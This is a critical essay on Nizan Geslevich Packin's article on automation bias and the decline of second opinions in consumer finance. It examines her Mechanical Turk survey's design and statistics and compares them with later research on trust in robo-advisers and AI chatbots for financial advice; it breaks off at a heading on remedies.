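# Nizan Geslevich Packin's "Consumer Finance and AI: The Death of Second Opinions?"

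## What the article argues

*Consumer Finance and AI: The Death of Second Opinions?* (2020) is a law review article by Nizan Geslevich Packin about people who take financial advice from software. Packin argues that consumers have come to treat algorithms as superior experts on money and therefore stop asking anyone else. The article was published in volume 22 of the *NYU Journal of Legislation and Public Policy*, which gives its pages as 319 to 374, although the University of Haifa's catalogue entry gives 101 to 159. Packin was then an associate professor at Baruch College, part of the City University of New York. She is now a law professor at the University of Haifa and deputy director of its Center for Cyber Law and Policy, according to the university's page *Prof. Nitzan Geslevich Packin*, which also lists her affiliation with Baruch's business school.

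Consumer finance covers the loans, mortgages, cards, savings and investments that households use. By 2020 software already calculated credit scores, screened loan applications, flagged suspicious payments and gave investment advice. A robo-adviser, or "online automated investment advisor" in Packin's survey, recommends or manages investments automatically. A typical one asked a customer about age, goals and tolerance for risk, then put the money into a ready-made mix of funds. Chatbots that would discuss any question about money reached the public only later, so the robo-advisers Packin had in mind did one narrow job.

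### The taxi and the meaning of automation bias

Packin opens with a traveller in a taxi, on the way to a train that leaves only every few hours. The navigation app Waze predicts fifty minutes by its recommended route, which is too slow to catch the train, and seventy by the alternative. The traveller tries Google Maps and gets the same answer, not realising that Google owns Waze and has integrated the two. The traveller tells the driver to take the fifty-minute route and pays to change the booking. The driver, who has just come from the station, knows that the closed street causing the delay will reopen in a few minutes, and that the seventy-minute route will then take thirty or less. In the first version of the story, the traveller never asks him. Packin then imagines that the traveller does ask, but doesn't know what to do with two conflicting estimates.

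The navigation example is better than it first looks. A second opinion is a further judgement on the same question from another source, human or machine, sought before acting. Google Maps supplied one, but it was worthless because it came from the same company's data as Waze. The driver's opinion was worth having, even if Waze is usually better than he is, because he knew one fact that the app lacked. The confused ending partly supports the other side, since a second opinion does not settle which answer to believe.

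Packin calls the habit that keeps the traveller from asking "automation bias". She defines it as the "use of automation as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means accepting a computer's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing information. The definition comes from the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who took it from the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in her *Technological Due Process* (2008). Packin's abstract uses the term more loosely, for people's growing comfort with relying on algorithms. But someone who is comfortable relying on a robo-adviser because they looked into its record and found it good does not have automation bias as she defines it.

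### From convenience to deference

Packin begins her causal account with the falling cost of computing, which now lets small firms as well as Google and Amazon run sophisticated models. She concedes that the results, especially in consumer finance, are usually so accurate and efficient that relying on them is economically rational. On investing, she cites Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi's *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2018), which found that robo-advice reduced common behavioural biases among all investors but did not remove them.

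Packin argues that users' reliance on algorithms then turns into reverence. She draws on the sociologist Gil Eyal, who distinguishes experts, the people who profess a skill and hold the licences, from expertise, the capacity to do a task better and faster. Software can have this capacity without a licence, but Packin thinks users also grant algorithms the "institutional aura and halo effect" of qualified experts and take their output for absolute truth. This happens easily in finance because the public has little trust in the human professionals. The surveys she cites rank nurses and doctors near the top for public trust and bankers far below. She expects the effect to be weaker where people deal with professionals they trust, but that pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that customers choose robo-advisers because they distrust brokers.

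Once an algorithm has this standing, Packin argues, asking anyone else seems pointless or too much trouble. She illustrates the trouble with Serge Egelman, whose gift-card purchases kept setting off fraud-detection software. After repeated calls, staff at his bank and at Amazon told him they could not override it. (His case fits a thesis about deference poorly, because he repeatedly asked for a human judgement and nobody had the power to give him one.) In Packin's account, errors and biases then go unchallenged, even by people who dislike the answer they got, and she calls this "the death of the second opinion".

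Packin offers the least evidence for her claim that trust in algorithms leads consumers to stop seeking second opinions. She documents the trust with her own survey, in which people reported more confidence in an automated adviser's recommendation than in a stockbroker's, and she acknowledges contrary studies of algorithm aversion, the unwillingness to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err. But she relies mostly on analogy and anecdote to show that second opinions are disappearing. The word "death" in the title also implies that consumers used to seek them, and she gives no figures to show that they did. One of her footnotes suggests that people may not have checked the advice of human experts either. It cites a 2010 Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans were confident in their doctor's accuracy and only 29 percent felt the need to do their own research after medical advice.

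### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Packin wants people to seek second opinions only on some decisions. Her account of when one is worthwhile comes from *Second Opinions in Litigation* (1998), in which Michael Klausner, Geoffrey Miller and Richard Painter discuss clients consulting another lawyer. A second opinion is worthwhile when the stakes are high, when experts disagree or there are many options, and when the client is unhappy with the advice but unqualified to judge it. It can change the decision only if the client doesn't already have a fixed view. Moving one's retirement savings fits this description well.

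Packin draws on Vermeule's *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (2011) for the drawbacks of second opinions, though that essay is about legislatures and courts, not consumers. He lists the direct cost of getting the opinion, the delay, and the risk of indeterminacy if the two opinions differ. If the opinions are numbers, the layperson can average them. If they are choices with no middle option, she has to weigh the advisers' reasons, which she was unable to do in the first place, go by their qualifications and known biases, or find a third adviser and wait longer. The delay matters more to the traveller with a train to catch than to someone choosing a retirement portfolio, who can usually wait a week.

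On the other side of the ledger Vermeule puts the chance to cool off after a hasty first judgement, the confidence that comes from agreement, and the value of a different angle. The different angle matters most for Packin's purposes, and it depends on independence. Suppose two advisers estimate the same quantity, each with an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The average of the two estimates then has an error variance of

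σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

A second adviser halves the variance when ρ is 0 but adds nothing when ρ is 1. Google Maps in the taxi is roughly the second case. The main threat to a second opinion is therefore correlated errors, which are mistakes that two advisers tend to make in the same cases. Vermeule observes that experts with common training share blind spots, and he cites a review of laboratory experiments in which accuracy typically stopped improving after three to six opinions. He also notes that a less competent adviser can improve the result if his errors run in the opposite direction. The taxi driver may well be such an adviser.

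Another of Vermeule's conditions is that a second opinion is worth less when the first adviser is more accurate. This is a problem for Packin, who has already granted that financial algorithms are mostly accurate. If they are, a consumer who usually skips the second opinion is being sensible. She cites Vermeule's list of costs and his case for diverse advisers but does not address this point. Packin could answer that an algorithm can be accurate on average and still give bad advice to a customer whose circumstances the questionnaire missed, and that a person who cannot judge advice cannot tell whether she has found an accurate algorithm. This is a good answer, but it supports only the smaller claim that some consumers check too little when making some large decisions.

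### The harms

Packin lists many harms, some of them financial, such as hidden bias in opaque systems. A machine-learning model can predict well even when its users cannot tell which relationships in the data produced a given result. Zip codes can stand in for race, people with little online record may not be considered for offers, and an unfairly low credit score makes borrowing harder. The law offers limited help. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a plaintiff can challenge a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, but must identify the policy, show a statistical gap and prove that the policy caused it. Packin expects courts to treat the output of a constantly changing algorithm as a one-time decision rather than a policy, and firms to argue that their practices are a business necessity.

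Much of this material, however, relates only indirectly to Packin's thesis. A lender that uses a model to reject applicants is making a decision about them, whereas a robo-adviser gives consumers a recommendation. Automation bias can affect consumers only when they have a choice to make. Rejected applicants have not deferred to anything, and for them a second opinion means applying to another lender, who may well use the same credit score. Steering fits the thesis better. Packin cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who points out that lenders paid brokers before the 2008 crisis to push home buyers towards costlier loans, and that recommendation software could do the same. In that case, customers trust slanted advice and pay more because they did not compare alternatives.

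Packin's remaining claims of harm are about culture. She links the wish for a second opinion to creativity, critical thinking and collaboration, and fears that people who hand over their decisions will lose the ability to make them. She cites navigation research in which volunteers who followed instructions showed none of the extra brain activity seen in those finding their own way. This is some evidence about route-finding, but weak evidence about what happens to a household that lets software rebalance its pension.

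Her argument about trying against the odds is weaker still. She writes that more than nine in ten startups fail, but that people learn from failure, and that a society that accepts every prediction will stop trying. As evidence of this learning, she cites a 20 percent success rate among founders who have failed before, against 18 percent for first-timers. The difference is small and could easily reflect which founders try again. She also appeals to people's fondness for underdogs, citing the finding that bettors put too much money on long shots. This habit loses money at the racetrack and would do the same in a retirement account, so an adviser that talked a customer out of it would be helping her.

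Packin also appeals to free choice. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she argues that democracy needs citizens who consider a range of options, and she values even the "sensation" of having options, however impractical they are. Borrowers have a more practical reason to want alternatives, since another lender may be cheaper, but Packin is concerned here with citizens, and we could not test her claim with a survey about investment advice.

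### Mortgages and the Hudson

Packin gives one example of consumers failing to seek second opinions in finance, which is the mortgage. The figures come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects borrowers. Its *Know before you owe mortgage shopping study* estimates that the average homebuyer loses about $300 a year by not comparing lenders. In recent studies, more than 30 percent of borrowers said they had not comparison shopped, and more than 75 percent said they had applied to only one lender. A later analysis of 2021 loans by Alexei Alexandrov and Elizabeth Saunders produced a higher estimate, which National Mortgage News reported in *Borrowers could save $100 per month by loan shopping*. Alexandrov also co-wrote the mortgage paper Packin cites.

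So the loss is real, and may be larger than Packin thought, but these figures don't show that algorithms caused it. The CFPB's *Factsheet* on mortgage shopping, from January 2015, reports that almost half of buyers did not shop around, and that those familiar with available rates were more likely to. Mortgage Daily, covering the same survey of about 2,000 people who had borrowed in 2013, adds that failure to shop around was most common among those who cared more about the lender or broker than about the loan's terms. The causes seem to be ignorance of prices and attachment to a particular firm or person. The bureau responded by putting a rate-comparison tool online, using software to encourage people to seek a second opinion.

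Packin's other main example is Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River on 15 January 2009 after a bird strike had disabled both engines. All 155 people aboard survived. Packin writes that an algorithm "would not and could not" have chosen the river, because it was not one of the programmable options. This describes software that picks from a list its programmers wrote. It fits poorly even with her own account of machine learning, in which systems find patterns that nobody specified in advance. It is also out of date, since by late 2026 general-purpose AI models work through open-ended problems and have solved mathematical problems that had stood for decades. A current model could easily propose the river, if only because its training data include many accounts of Sullenberger's landing.

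Sullenberger's landing is also an odd example to use in support of second opinions, because he had to decide at once and on his own judgement. Vermeule uses emergencies as his example of when not to seek a second opinion, because there is no time for one.

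## The survey experiment and what it shows

Packin's evidence that people trust algorithms more than human experts comes from a survey experiment she designed and ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors*, LeCompte dates an earlier version of Packin's paper to March 2019.

### Four versions of one question

The survey had 800 respondents in the United States. Each imagined investing part of their savings in the stock market after finding an adviser. The adviser was a "reputable stockbroker" for half of them and a "reputable online automated investment advisor" for the other half. About half of all respondents imagined investing 15 percent of their savings and the rest 60 percent, so that Packin could test whether higher stakes would change the answers. The two adviser types and two amounts made four versions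 of the question, and each respondent read one.

The question ended with "How confident are you that you got the best recommendation possible". Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("extremely positive") to 5 ("not at all positive"), so a lower number means more confidence. They then learned that the investment had lost 30 percent of its value, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use the same service again.

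Showing each person only one adviser hides the comparison between humans and software, so respondents can't adjust their answers to suit it. If the groups are alike to begin with, any difference in their answers must come from the few words that differ between the versions they saw. Random assignment is the usual way to make groups alike. Packin calls the study an experiment but never says she assigned people at random, though she probably did, since survey software makes it easy.

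A bigger weakness is that respondents never saw a recommendation. Packin describes the groups as receiving advice to invest 15 or 60 percent of their funds, but in the survey question the respondent has already decided on the amount before finding an adviser, and the adviser's recommendation is not specified. So respondents were rating what they expect from a type of adviser. The survey in the FINRA Foundation's *The Machines Are Coming (With Personal Finance Information). Do We Trust Them?* (2024) gave people a specific market prediction to judge and varied only its stated source. Thirty-four percent trusted it when it was attributed to AI, and 33 percent when it was attributed to a financial professional.

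### The results

Respondents with the automated adviser were more confident that they had got the best recommendation. Packin tested this difference with a regression that held respondents' other characteristics constant. She ran it separately for the 404 people who invested 15 percent and the 373 who invested 60 percent, and reports a significant preference for the algorithm in both groups. The two groups total 777 people, and she does not explain what happened to the other 23. Age, gender, social class, college education, race and political ideology had no significant effect.

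LeCompte summarises this result as consistent across demographics, which goes further than the tests Packin describes. If age has no significant effect in such a regression, older people were not detectably more or less confident overall, but they might still have favoured the algorithm less than younger people did. Packin would have had to test whether the gap in confidence between the advisers varied with age, and she mentions no such test.

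She also compared the two groups' average ratings with a t-test and reports a p-value of 0.00. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference between the groups. It can't be exactly zero here, so 0.00 must be rounded from a value below 0.005.

After the 30 percent loss, respondents with the automated adviser were still more willing to use the same service again. Packin gives the p-value for this result as 0.14 and, in the next sentence, as 0.14 percent. A p-value of 0.14 would miss the usual threshold of 0.05, but the appendix gives 0.0014, so 0.14 percent is correct. The appendix figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction, although Packin describes her t-test as two-tailed. Doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0028, which is still well below the threshold.

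### How large the difference is

A significant result is one that would be surprising if chance alone were at work. It need not be large. With enough respondents, even a trivial difference becomes significant. For two groups of equal size with N people in total, whose averages differ by d standard deviations, the test statistic is roughly

t = d√N / 2.

The text of the article gives no average ratings, but this formula allows an estimate of the gap in willingness to return after the loss. A one-sided p-value of 0.0014 corresponds to a t of about 3.0. If all 777 people answered and the two groups were equal, then

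d ≈ 2 × 3.0 / √777 ≈ 0.21.

The groups' average ratings differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, which would be ordinary for a five-point scale, that is a difference of about a fifth of a point.

If we draw one person at random from each group, the chance that the person from the algorithm group is the more willing one is about 56 percent, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent if the type of adviser made no difference. This figure is Φ(0.21/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, because the difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single rating. The same gap would not have been significant with only 100 respondents (t of about 1.1), while a gap a tenth as large would have been just as significant as Packin's with 77,700 respondents.

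By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small. The 2013 primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that such benchmarks are arbitrary, and that a treatment which reliably reduced suicides would be important even at a d of 0.1. A slight preference for robo-advisers could also move a lot of money if millions of savers shared it. But a slight preference is much weaker than the "superior authority" in Packin's abstract, and LeCompte overstates the result when he writes that investors are "much more comfortable" with algorithms.

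The gap in confidence before the loss is harder to estimate. A p-value below 0.005 implies a gap of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, but it could be considerably larger. The gap also doesn't show how confident either group was. Both groups could have doubted their adviser, the algorithm group slightly less, and the test would still have been significant. People who treat an algorithm as an unquestionable authority should give answers near the top of the scale.

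### A stockbroker and a robo-adviser

Packin reads the difference as trust in algorithms over human experts, but the survey question was about a stockbroker. Brokers have traditionally earned commissions on their customers' trades, so a customer has good reason to wonder whether a broker's recommendation is the best one possible. Packin says in a footnote that the survey deliberately gave no further information about the human expert, and that the law treats brokers, insurance salespeople and registered investment advisers differently. A question about a fee-only adviser, who earns nothing from the products she recommends, might have produced a smaller gap or none.

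Packin has replied to part of this objection. Wealth Professional's *Should investors shed their pro-robo bias?* reports on a column she wrote for the *Wall Street Journal*, in which she dismissed the idea that people preferred the algorithm because it was cheaper or more accessible, since the survey included no information about either. This is not convincing, because people use what they already know when they answer a question, and Packin writes in a piece for Bottom Line that robo-advisers typically cost less than human ones. Cost matters even more in the follow-up question, because a customer who has just lost 30 percent of an investment may well prefer to stay with the service that charges less.

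The survey also involved no choice between the two advisers. The article says that respondents "preferred" the algorithm, and one footnote even refers to those who "initially chose" the algorithmic advice, but nobody chose anything. When pollsters do offer the choice, people tend to favour humans. In the Harris Poll survey behind NerdWallet's *Humans vs. Robots*, 84 percent of Americans said they would rather work with a human financial adviser, and investors who compared the two for Gallup in 2016 rated humans higher on most qualities. These results don't refute Packin's, since a person can be confident in a robo-adviser and still want someone to talk to. They do make it hard to describe her result as a preference. (Rating advisers separately need not create a bias towards algorithms either: Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave algorithmic advice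 more weight whether they saw it alone or alongside human advice.)

### The 30 percent loss

Packin's abstract says that consumers continue to favour algorithms even after "outright mistakes by the algorithm". The survey described an investment that had turned out less successful than the respondent had hoped, but it described no mistake. Shares can fall by 30 percent without anyone having given bad advice, and the US stock market fell by about a third in February and March 2020, shortly before the article appeared. A respondent could sensibly reason that markets sometimes crash and that the adviser was not to blame.

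The follow-up question also can't show how the loss affected trust, because respondents answered a different question beforehand. They rated their confidence in the recommendation before the loss and their likelihood of using the service again after it. Willingness to return may have fallen equally in both groups. It could even have fallen further in the algorithm group, which started out more confident, and still have ended up higher there. That larger drop would be algorithm aversion, which Packin takes her result to count against. She would have needed to ask the same question before and after the loss to rule it out.

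### Who answered, and what they had at stake

Packin acknowledges that her respondents may not represent the public. People who earn money by taking surveys online are comfortable with technology and may already be more likely to trust an algorithm. This doesn't make the comparison between her groups unfair, because they all came from the same pool, but the gap may well be smaller among Americans in general.

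It is also unclear how many of the survey's respondents were investors. Packin calls them "800 investors" in her Bottom Line piece, but in the law review article she describes them only as survey respondents based in the United States. In 2016, about 40 percent of American adults were investors by Gallup's definition, which required at least $10,000 in stocks, bonds or funds. Even among these investors, 55 percent were unfamiliar with robo-advisers. Some of Packin's respondents may therefore have been guessing at what an online automated investment adviser does.

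The money was also imaginary, which probably explains little of the gap between the groups but makes the stakes hard to interpret. People might ask a spouse or compare fees before handing over 60 percent of their real savings, but paid survey respondents have no reason to do either, and they may not find 60 percent of imaginary savings more frightening than 15 percent.

### The question that nobody asked

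Packin never asked respondents whether they would seek a second opinion, which is the most serious gap between the survey and the article's title. Her introduction nevertheless says that the article "finds" that outsourcing decisions to algorithms and seeing them as superior experts are associated with seeking fewer second opinions. Because the survey didn't measure this, she has to infer it from the result about trust.

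The inference is plausible, since doubt is a common reason for asking someone else. But a modest difference in confidence would produce an even smaller difference in checking. If the two groups differed by 0.3 standard deviations in confidence, and confidence and checking had a correlation of −0.3, the groups would differ by only about 0.09 standard deviations in checking. People also seek second opinions for reasons that have little to do with confidence, such as the size of the sum or having a relative who works in finance.

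An earlier survey by the consulting firm Accenture came closer to testing whether people seek second opinions. InvestmentNews' *Millennials like blend of robo and human advice* (2017) reports that many of the younger investors surveyed trusted neither computers nor human advisers enough to act on their advice without consulting someone else first. What people say they do is weak evidence, but these answers give no sign that second opinions were dying.

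### A direct test

A better experiment would give people with savings $100 of real money each to invest and let them buy a second opinion. Researchers would show everyone the same written recommendation, attributing it at random to a human adviser or to an algorithm. To avoid lying, they could use a recommendation that a human adviser and a robo-adviser had both actually made. Both groups would read that the adviser charges the same fee and earns nothing from the choice. Before investing, each person could pay $1 for a recommendation from another source, and the main result would be the share of each group who paid.

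Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, measured whether customers followed the advice, which is more informative than how confident they felt. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin ran three randomised experiments in which people received second opinions alongside an AI model's recommendations, and tracked both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. An investment version would also need to track both, because participants who pay a dollar to check good advice waste that money. The researchers could give half the participants a sound first recommendation and the rest a clearly unsuitable one, such as a portfolio of volatile shares for someone who needs the money next month. Automation bias would show up as participants failing to check unsuitable advice from an algorithm when they would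 have checked the same advice from a human.

The test would need more people than Packin's survey had. If 40 percent of the human-adviser group bought a second opinion and 35 percent of the algorithm group did, researchers would need nearly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. They should ask about confidence only after the decision, so that the question doesn't prompt people to check. They would have to repeat the experiment over several years, at the same price, to find out whether second opinions are declining.

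## Later evidence on trust in algorithms and on checking their advice

Researchers can ask whether people rate an algorithm's advice above a human's, whether they follow it, whether they return to it after it fails them, and whether they check it elsewhere. The answers can differ even for one person, who may think highly of a robo-adviser, never act on its recommendation, and ask her brother what he would do. In Packin's survey, people said how they rated the advice and whether they would return to it after a failure, but the title of her article is about checking.

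### Aversion and appreciation

The idea of algorithm aversion comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. Packin describes them in a long footnote, using an interview that Dietvorst gave. In a practice round, some participants saw only the algorithm's forecasts, some made only their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether to rely on the algorithm's forecasts or their own in a round that paid more for accuracy. Most of those who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it. Those who had seen it were significantly less likely to choose it, even when its forecasts had been more accurate than theirs. Seeing their own errors did not make people similarly reluctant to rely on their own judgement. In later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

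Logg and colleagues, whose 2019 paper gave algorithm appreciation its name, measured how far people move towards advice. A participant estimates something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then sees some advice and estimates again. The weight she gives the advice is

w = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If she first guesses 160 pounds, sees advice of 180 and settles on 170, w is 0.5. In several such tasks, people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. This finding only compares the two sources of advice, so someone who moves halfway towards an algorithm's advice and a third of the way towards a person's shows algorithm appreciation, even though she still relies heavily on her own first guess. Automation bias in Packin's strict sense would put w close to 1.

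These two lines of research conflict less than their names suggest, because they mostly compare algorithms with different alternatives. In the experiments Packin describes, the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg's participants mainly compared an algorithm with other people, and their appreciation weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. They also got no feedback on how well the algorithm had done, whereas Dietvorst found aversion in people who had seen it err. Packin's first question, which compares software with a stockbroker before anything has gone wrong, is therefore closer to Logg's experiments than to Dietvorst's. Packin makes a similar point in a footnote, where she writes that Dietvorst's research concerned "a very specific aspect of humans versus algorithms".

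*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes both aversion to algorithms and preference for them as dependent on context, and notes that experts in a field tend to be more averse. If so, a preference for robo-advisers among online survey-takers may not extend to experienced investors.

### Experiments with investments

Experiments in finance give Packin less support than Logg's estimating tasks do. Four months after her article appeared, Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, reported five experiments with 3,828 participants on whether people want humans or algorithms to manage investments. In the first, participants found it less permissible for an algorithm acting on its own to exclude the shares of morally controversial companies from a fund than for a human manager to do so. Telling them that the exclusions might cost them money made no difference. In another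 experiment, people also objected to an algorithm having the power to buy more of the controversial shares.

This contradicts Packin on how people rate algorithms, though it concerns a slightly different question. Whether software should be allowed to decide alone about tobacco or weapons shares is partly a moral question, and people may trust software to calculate but not to make moral choices. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the aversion also appeared when the investments were in uncontroversial industries. A better reason for caution about the contradiction is that these algorithms made the decisions themselves, while Packin's only advised, and a saver can welcome a recommendation from software that she would not allow to trade for her.

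In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) had young adults act as investors and tie their own payment to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two, even though young people might be expected to favour software. They also didn't lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human manager after seeing it err. This goes against Dietvorst's finding, but it doesn't support Packin's finding that people remain keener on the algorithm after a loss. It is better evidence than hers on that point, because the participants saw actual results and had money at stake.

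Where people are averse to algorithms, that aversion may fade with practice. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked people to forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, and found that they became less reluctant to use an algorithm as they gained experience. Packin's single question about a single loss can't measure this kind of learning.

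### When the adviser is a chatbot

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) points out that in most of this research the experimenter fixes the algorithm's output in advance, as a number or a short recommendation. A general-purpose chatbot explains its reasoning and answers follow-up questions, so the way it communicates may affect people as much as the fact that it is a machine.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested the two influences separately. They showed 285 American adults advice on money decisions written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same across styles. They also varied the source label, so some readers saw the correct source, some a wrong one and some none.

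Readers rated the planner's style about a third of a standard deviation higher than the AI style for clarity, reasoning and fit to the situation. They also rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation less likely to mislead or cause financial harm. An AI label made no significant difference to any of these ratings. An expert label raised readers' intention to follow the advice by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with no label.

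Packin's survey varied the type of adviser and the share of savings invested but showed no advice, so the effect of the labels is the closer comparison with it. The expert label had an effect about as large as the gap in her follow-up question, but it favoured the human. Two-thirds of these readers had already used AI for personal finance. One likely reason for the different result is that the human was a certified planner rather than a stockbroker. The near-tie between AI and financial professionals in the FINRA Foundation's survey fits this explanation.

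*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for Packin's underlying worry. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and asked each to play an investor, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. A chatbot interviewed each participant about their preferences, then discussed four shares with them one at a time. Afterwards, the participants ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with one based on an expert's scores. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

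The correlation averaged 0.11 with a chatbot that made no use of the interview and 0.31 with one that did. With the second chatbot, the correlation was 0.48 when the interview had correctly identified more than half of the investor's preferences. When it had not, the correlation was −0.23, meaning that participants tended to end up preferring the shares that suited them less.

Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated both chatbots 5.69 out of 7 for knowledge of the shares, and their ratings for trust, usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use a chatbot with an extroverted personality than one with a conscientious personality (5.46 against 4.89), although the extroverted one led to worse rankings (0.12 against 0.26).

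With only 29 people in the main comparison, the study would usually miss a difference in ratings of less than about half a standard deviation, so participants may have had a modest ability to tell the chatbots apart. The chatbots also ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably mishandle fewer interviews. But using a better model does not make people better at spotting its remaining mistakes. If people can't distinguish good advice from bad, their confidence is a poor guide to when they need a second opinion. This supports Packin's argument more than her own survey does. However, it doesn't show that the problem is specific to algorithms, because no human adviser took part in the discussions of shares, and clients may be just as bad at judging a broker.

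Some of the mistakes also start with the customer. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) finds that chatbots' recommendations are broadly consistent with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how households should spread spending over working life and retirement. But the advice depends on what people ask and varies with their gender, financial literacy and experience of AI. A saver who forgets to mention her debts to one chatbot will probably forget with the next, and both may then give the same wrong answer.

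### Distrust and heavy use

Press reports in August 2026 described Americans as using AI for financial advice while distrusting it. Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) adds in its headline that "another 70% don't trust it". The figures come from a Gallup survey of 5,075 American adults, conducted with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice. Gallup's own account, by Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, gives 18 percent, and this is a share of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year. Three-quarters of adults had done so, which makes the users

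0.75 × 0.18 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percent of all adults. About three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise with money, although only 3 percent had a great deal.

The findings are less paradoxical than the headline implies, because more people had some confidence in AI than had used it, and the users could all come from the confident group. The published figures don't show whether they do. Edward Jones has a commercial interest in the contrast between use and trust. In InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026), the firm's head of wealth management calls the gap good news for advisers.

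Other surveys show much heavier use. Kapadia and colleagues cite one of 4,000 American consumers, 51 percent of whom had used AI for financial advice or information, a category that could include asking what an index fund is. If that figure is right, and only three in ten have any real confidence in AI, many people must be using AI without much trust in it. Cost is one reason. Morga (2026) notes in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, the Associated Press report on the Gallup survey, that a professional adviser can be expensive, whereas asking a chatbot costs little. Among Gen Z and millennial adults who had sought guidance, about a quarter had used AI, while only 14 percent of Gen Z and 21 percent of millennials had gone to a professional adviser.

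People can also distrust the companies that use AI rather than the advice it gives them. *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, a 2026 white paper from Consumer Reports, draws on the organisation's survey of 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025. Forty-two percent had a negative view of the growing use of AI in financial services, and 18 percent had a positive one. Fewer than one in ten completely trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly in any of the services listed, though complete trust is a demanding standard. These questions were about how companies use AI on their customers. Someone who fears that her bank's model will refuse her a loan may still happily ask a chatbot to explain the refusal.

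The survey is also relevant to Packin's opening story. Seventy-five percent of respondents were comfortable with AI recommending a driving route, but only 18 percent were comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgage applications. The two questions are not fully comparable, because approving or denying a mortgage is a decision rather than a recommendation. Even so, a passenger who accepts whatever Waze tells her may be much warier of AI with her money, and Packin's argument moves rather quickly from trust in navigation apps to trust in AI for financial matters.

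### How many people check

The most direct evidence on second opinions comes from a July 2026 survey of 2,278 adults by New York Life, which sells insurance and financial advice. Randall (2026) reports in *AI financial advice sparks demand for human advisors among Gen Z* that 82 percent of those who had sought financial guidance from AI rated it good or better, but only 23 percent had acted on it without first seeking further validation. People can therefore rate AI advice highly and still check it often, which is a problem for Packin's argument that trust in AI leads to the death of the second opinion.

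Some of the other 77 percent may have ignored the advice rather than checked it. Among people who did not act at once, 54 percent searched the internet, 31 percent asked a friend or relative, 29 percent tried a second AI tool, and about as many went to a financial professional (respondents could pick several answers). If everyone in the 77 percent answered this question, about 42 percent of all those who had sought AI guidance searched online and about 22 percent consulted a second AI tool. Some of these checks are weak. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a person who looks up a chatbot's answer may get a second answer from a similar model.

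Forty-two percent of AI users had asked about budgeting and saving, and 39 percent about the basics of investing, but only 12 percent about retirement planning. By Packin's own account of when a second opinion is worth getting, it is usually sensible to act on a tip about grocery spending without checking it. To show harmful automation bias, the survey would have to report how many of the 23 percent were moving large sums.

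Forty percent of Gen Z adults said that AI tools made them feel a greater need for a human professional, compared with 27 percent of adults overall. This is the opposite of the effect Packin describes, although the company behind the survey offers advisers and so has an interest in this result. But half of respondents were comfortable with AI making automatic investment decisions without human review, which fits her account.

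Figures for the harm done by unchecked advice are even less reliable. PBS News' *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) repeats the claim that 19 percent of people lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The claim comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial reason to publicise the failings of chatbots. Nineteen percent of all adults would be more than the 14 percent who, according to Gallup, had used AI for financial guidance in the past year, so the survey must have covered a wider range of uses, a longer period or a different group of people. A loss also does not prove that the advice was bad, and the same limitation applied to Packin's own follow-up question.

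None of these surveys can show whether checking has declined, because none repeats a question asked before people had robo-advisers or chatbots. The closest earlier comparison is the 2010 Gallup poll in Packin's footnote, in which 29 percent of Americans felt the need to do their own research after a doctor's advice. That poll was about medicine, and it measured whether people felt a need to check rather than whether they did. Still, people in 2026 seem, if anything, readier to check a chatbot than people in 2010 were to check a doctor.

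## The proposed remedies and how they hold up

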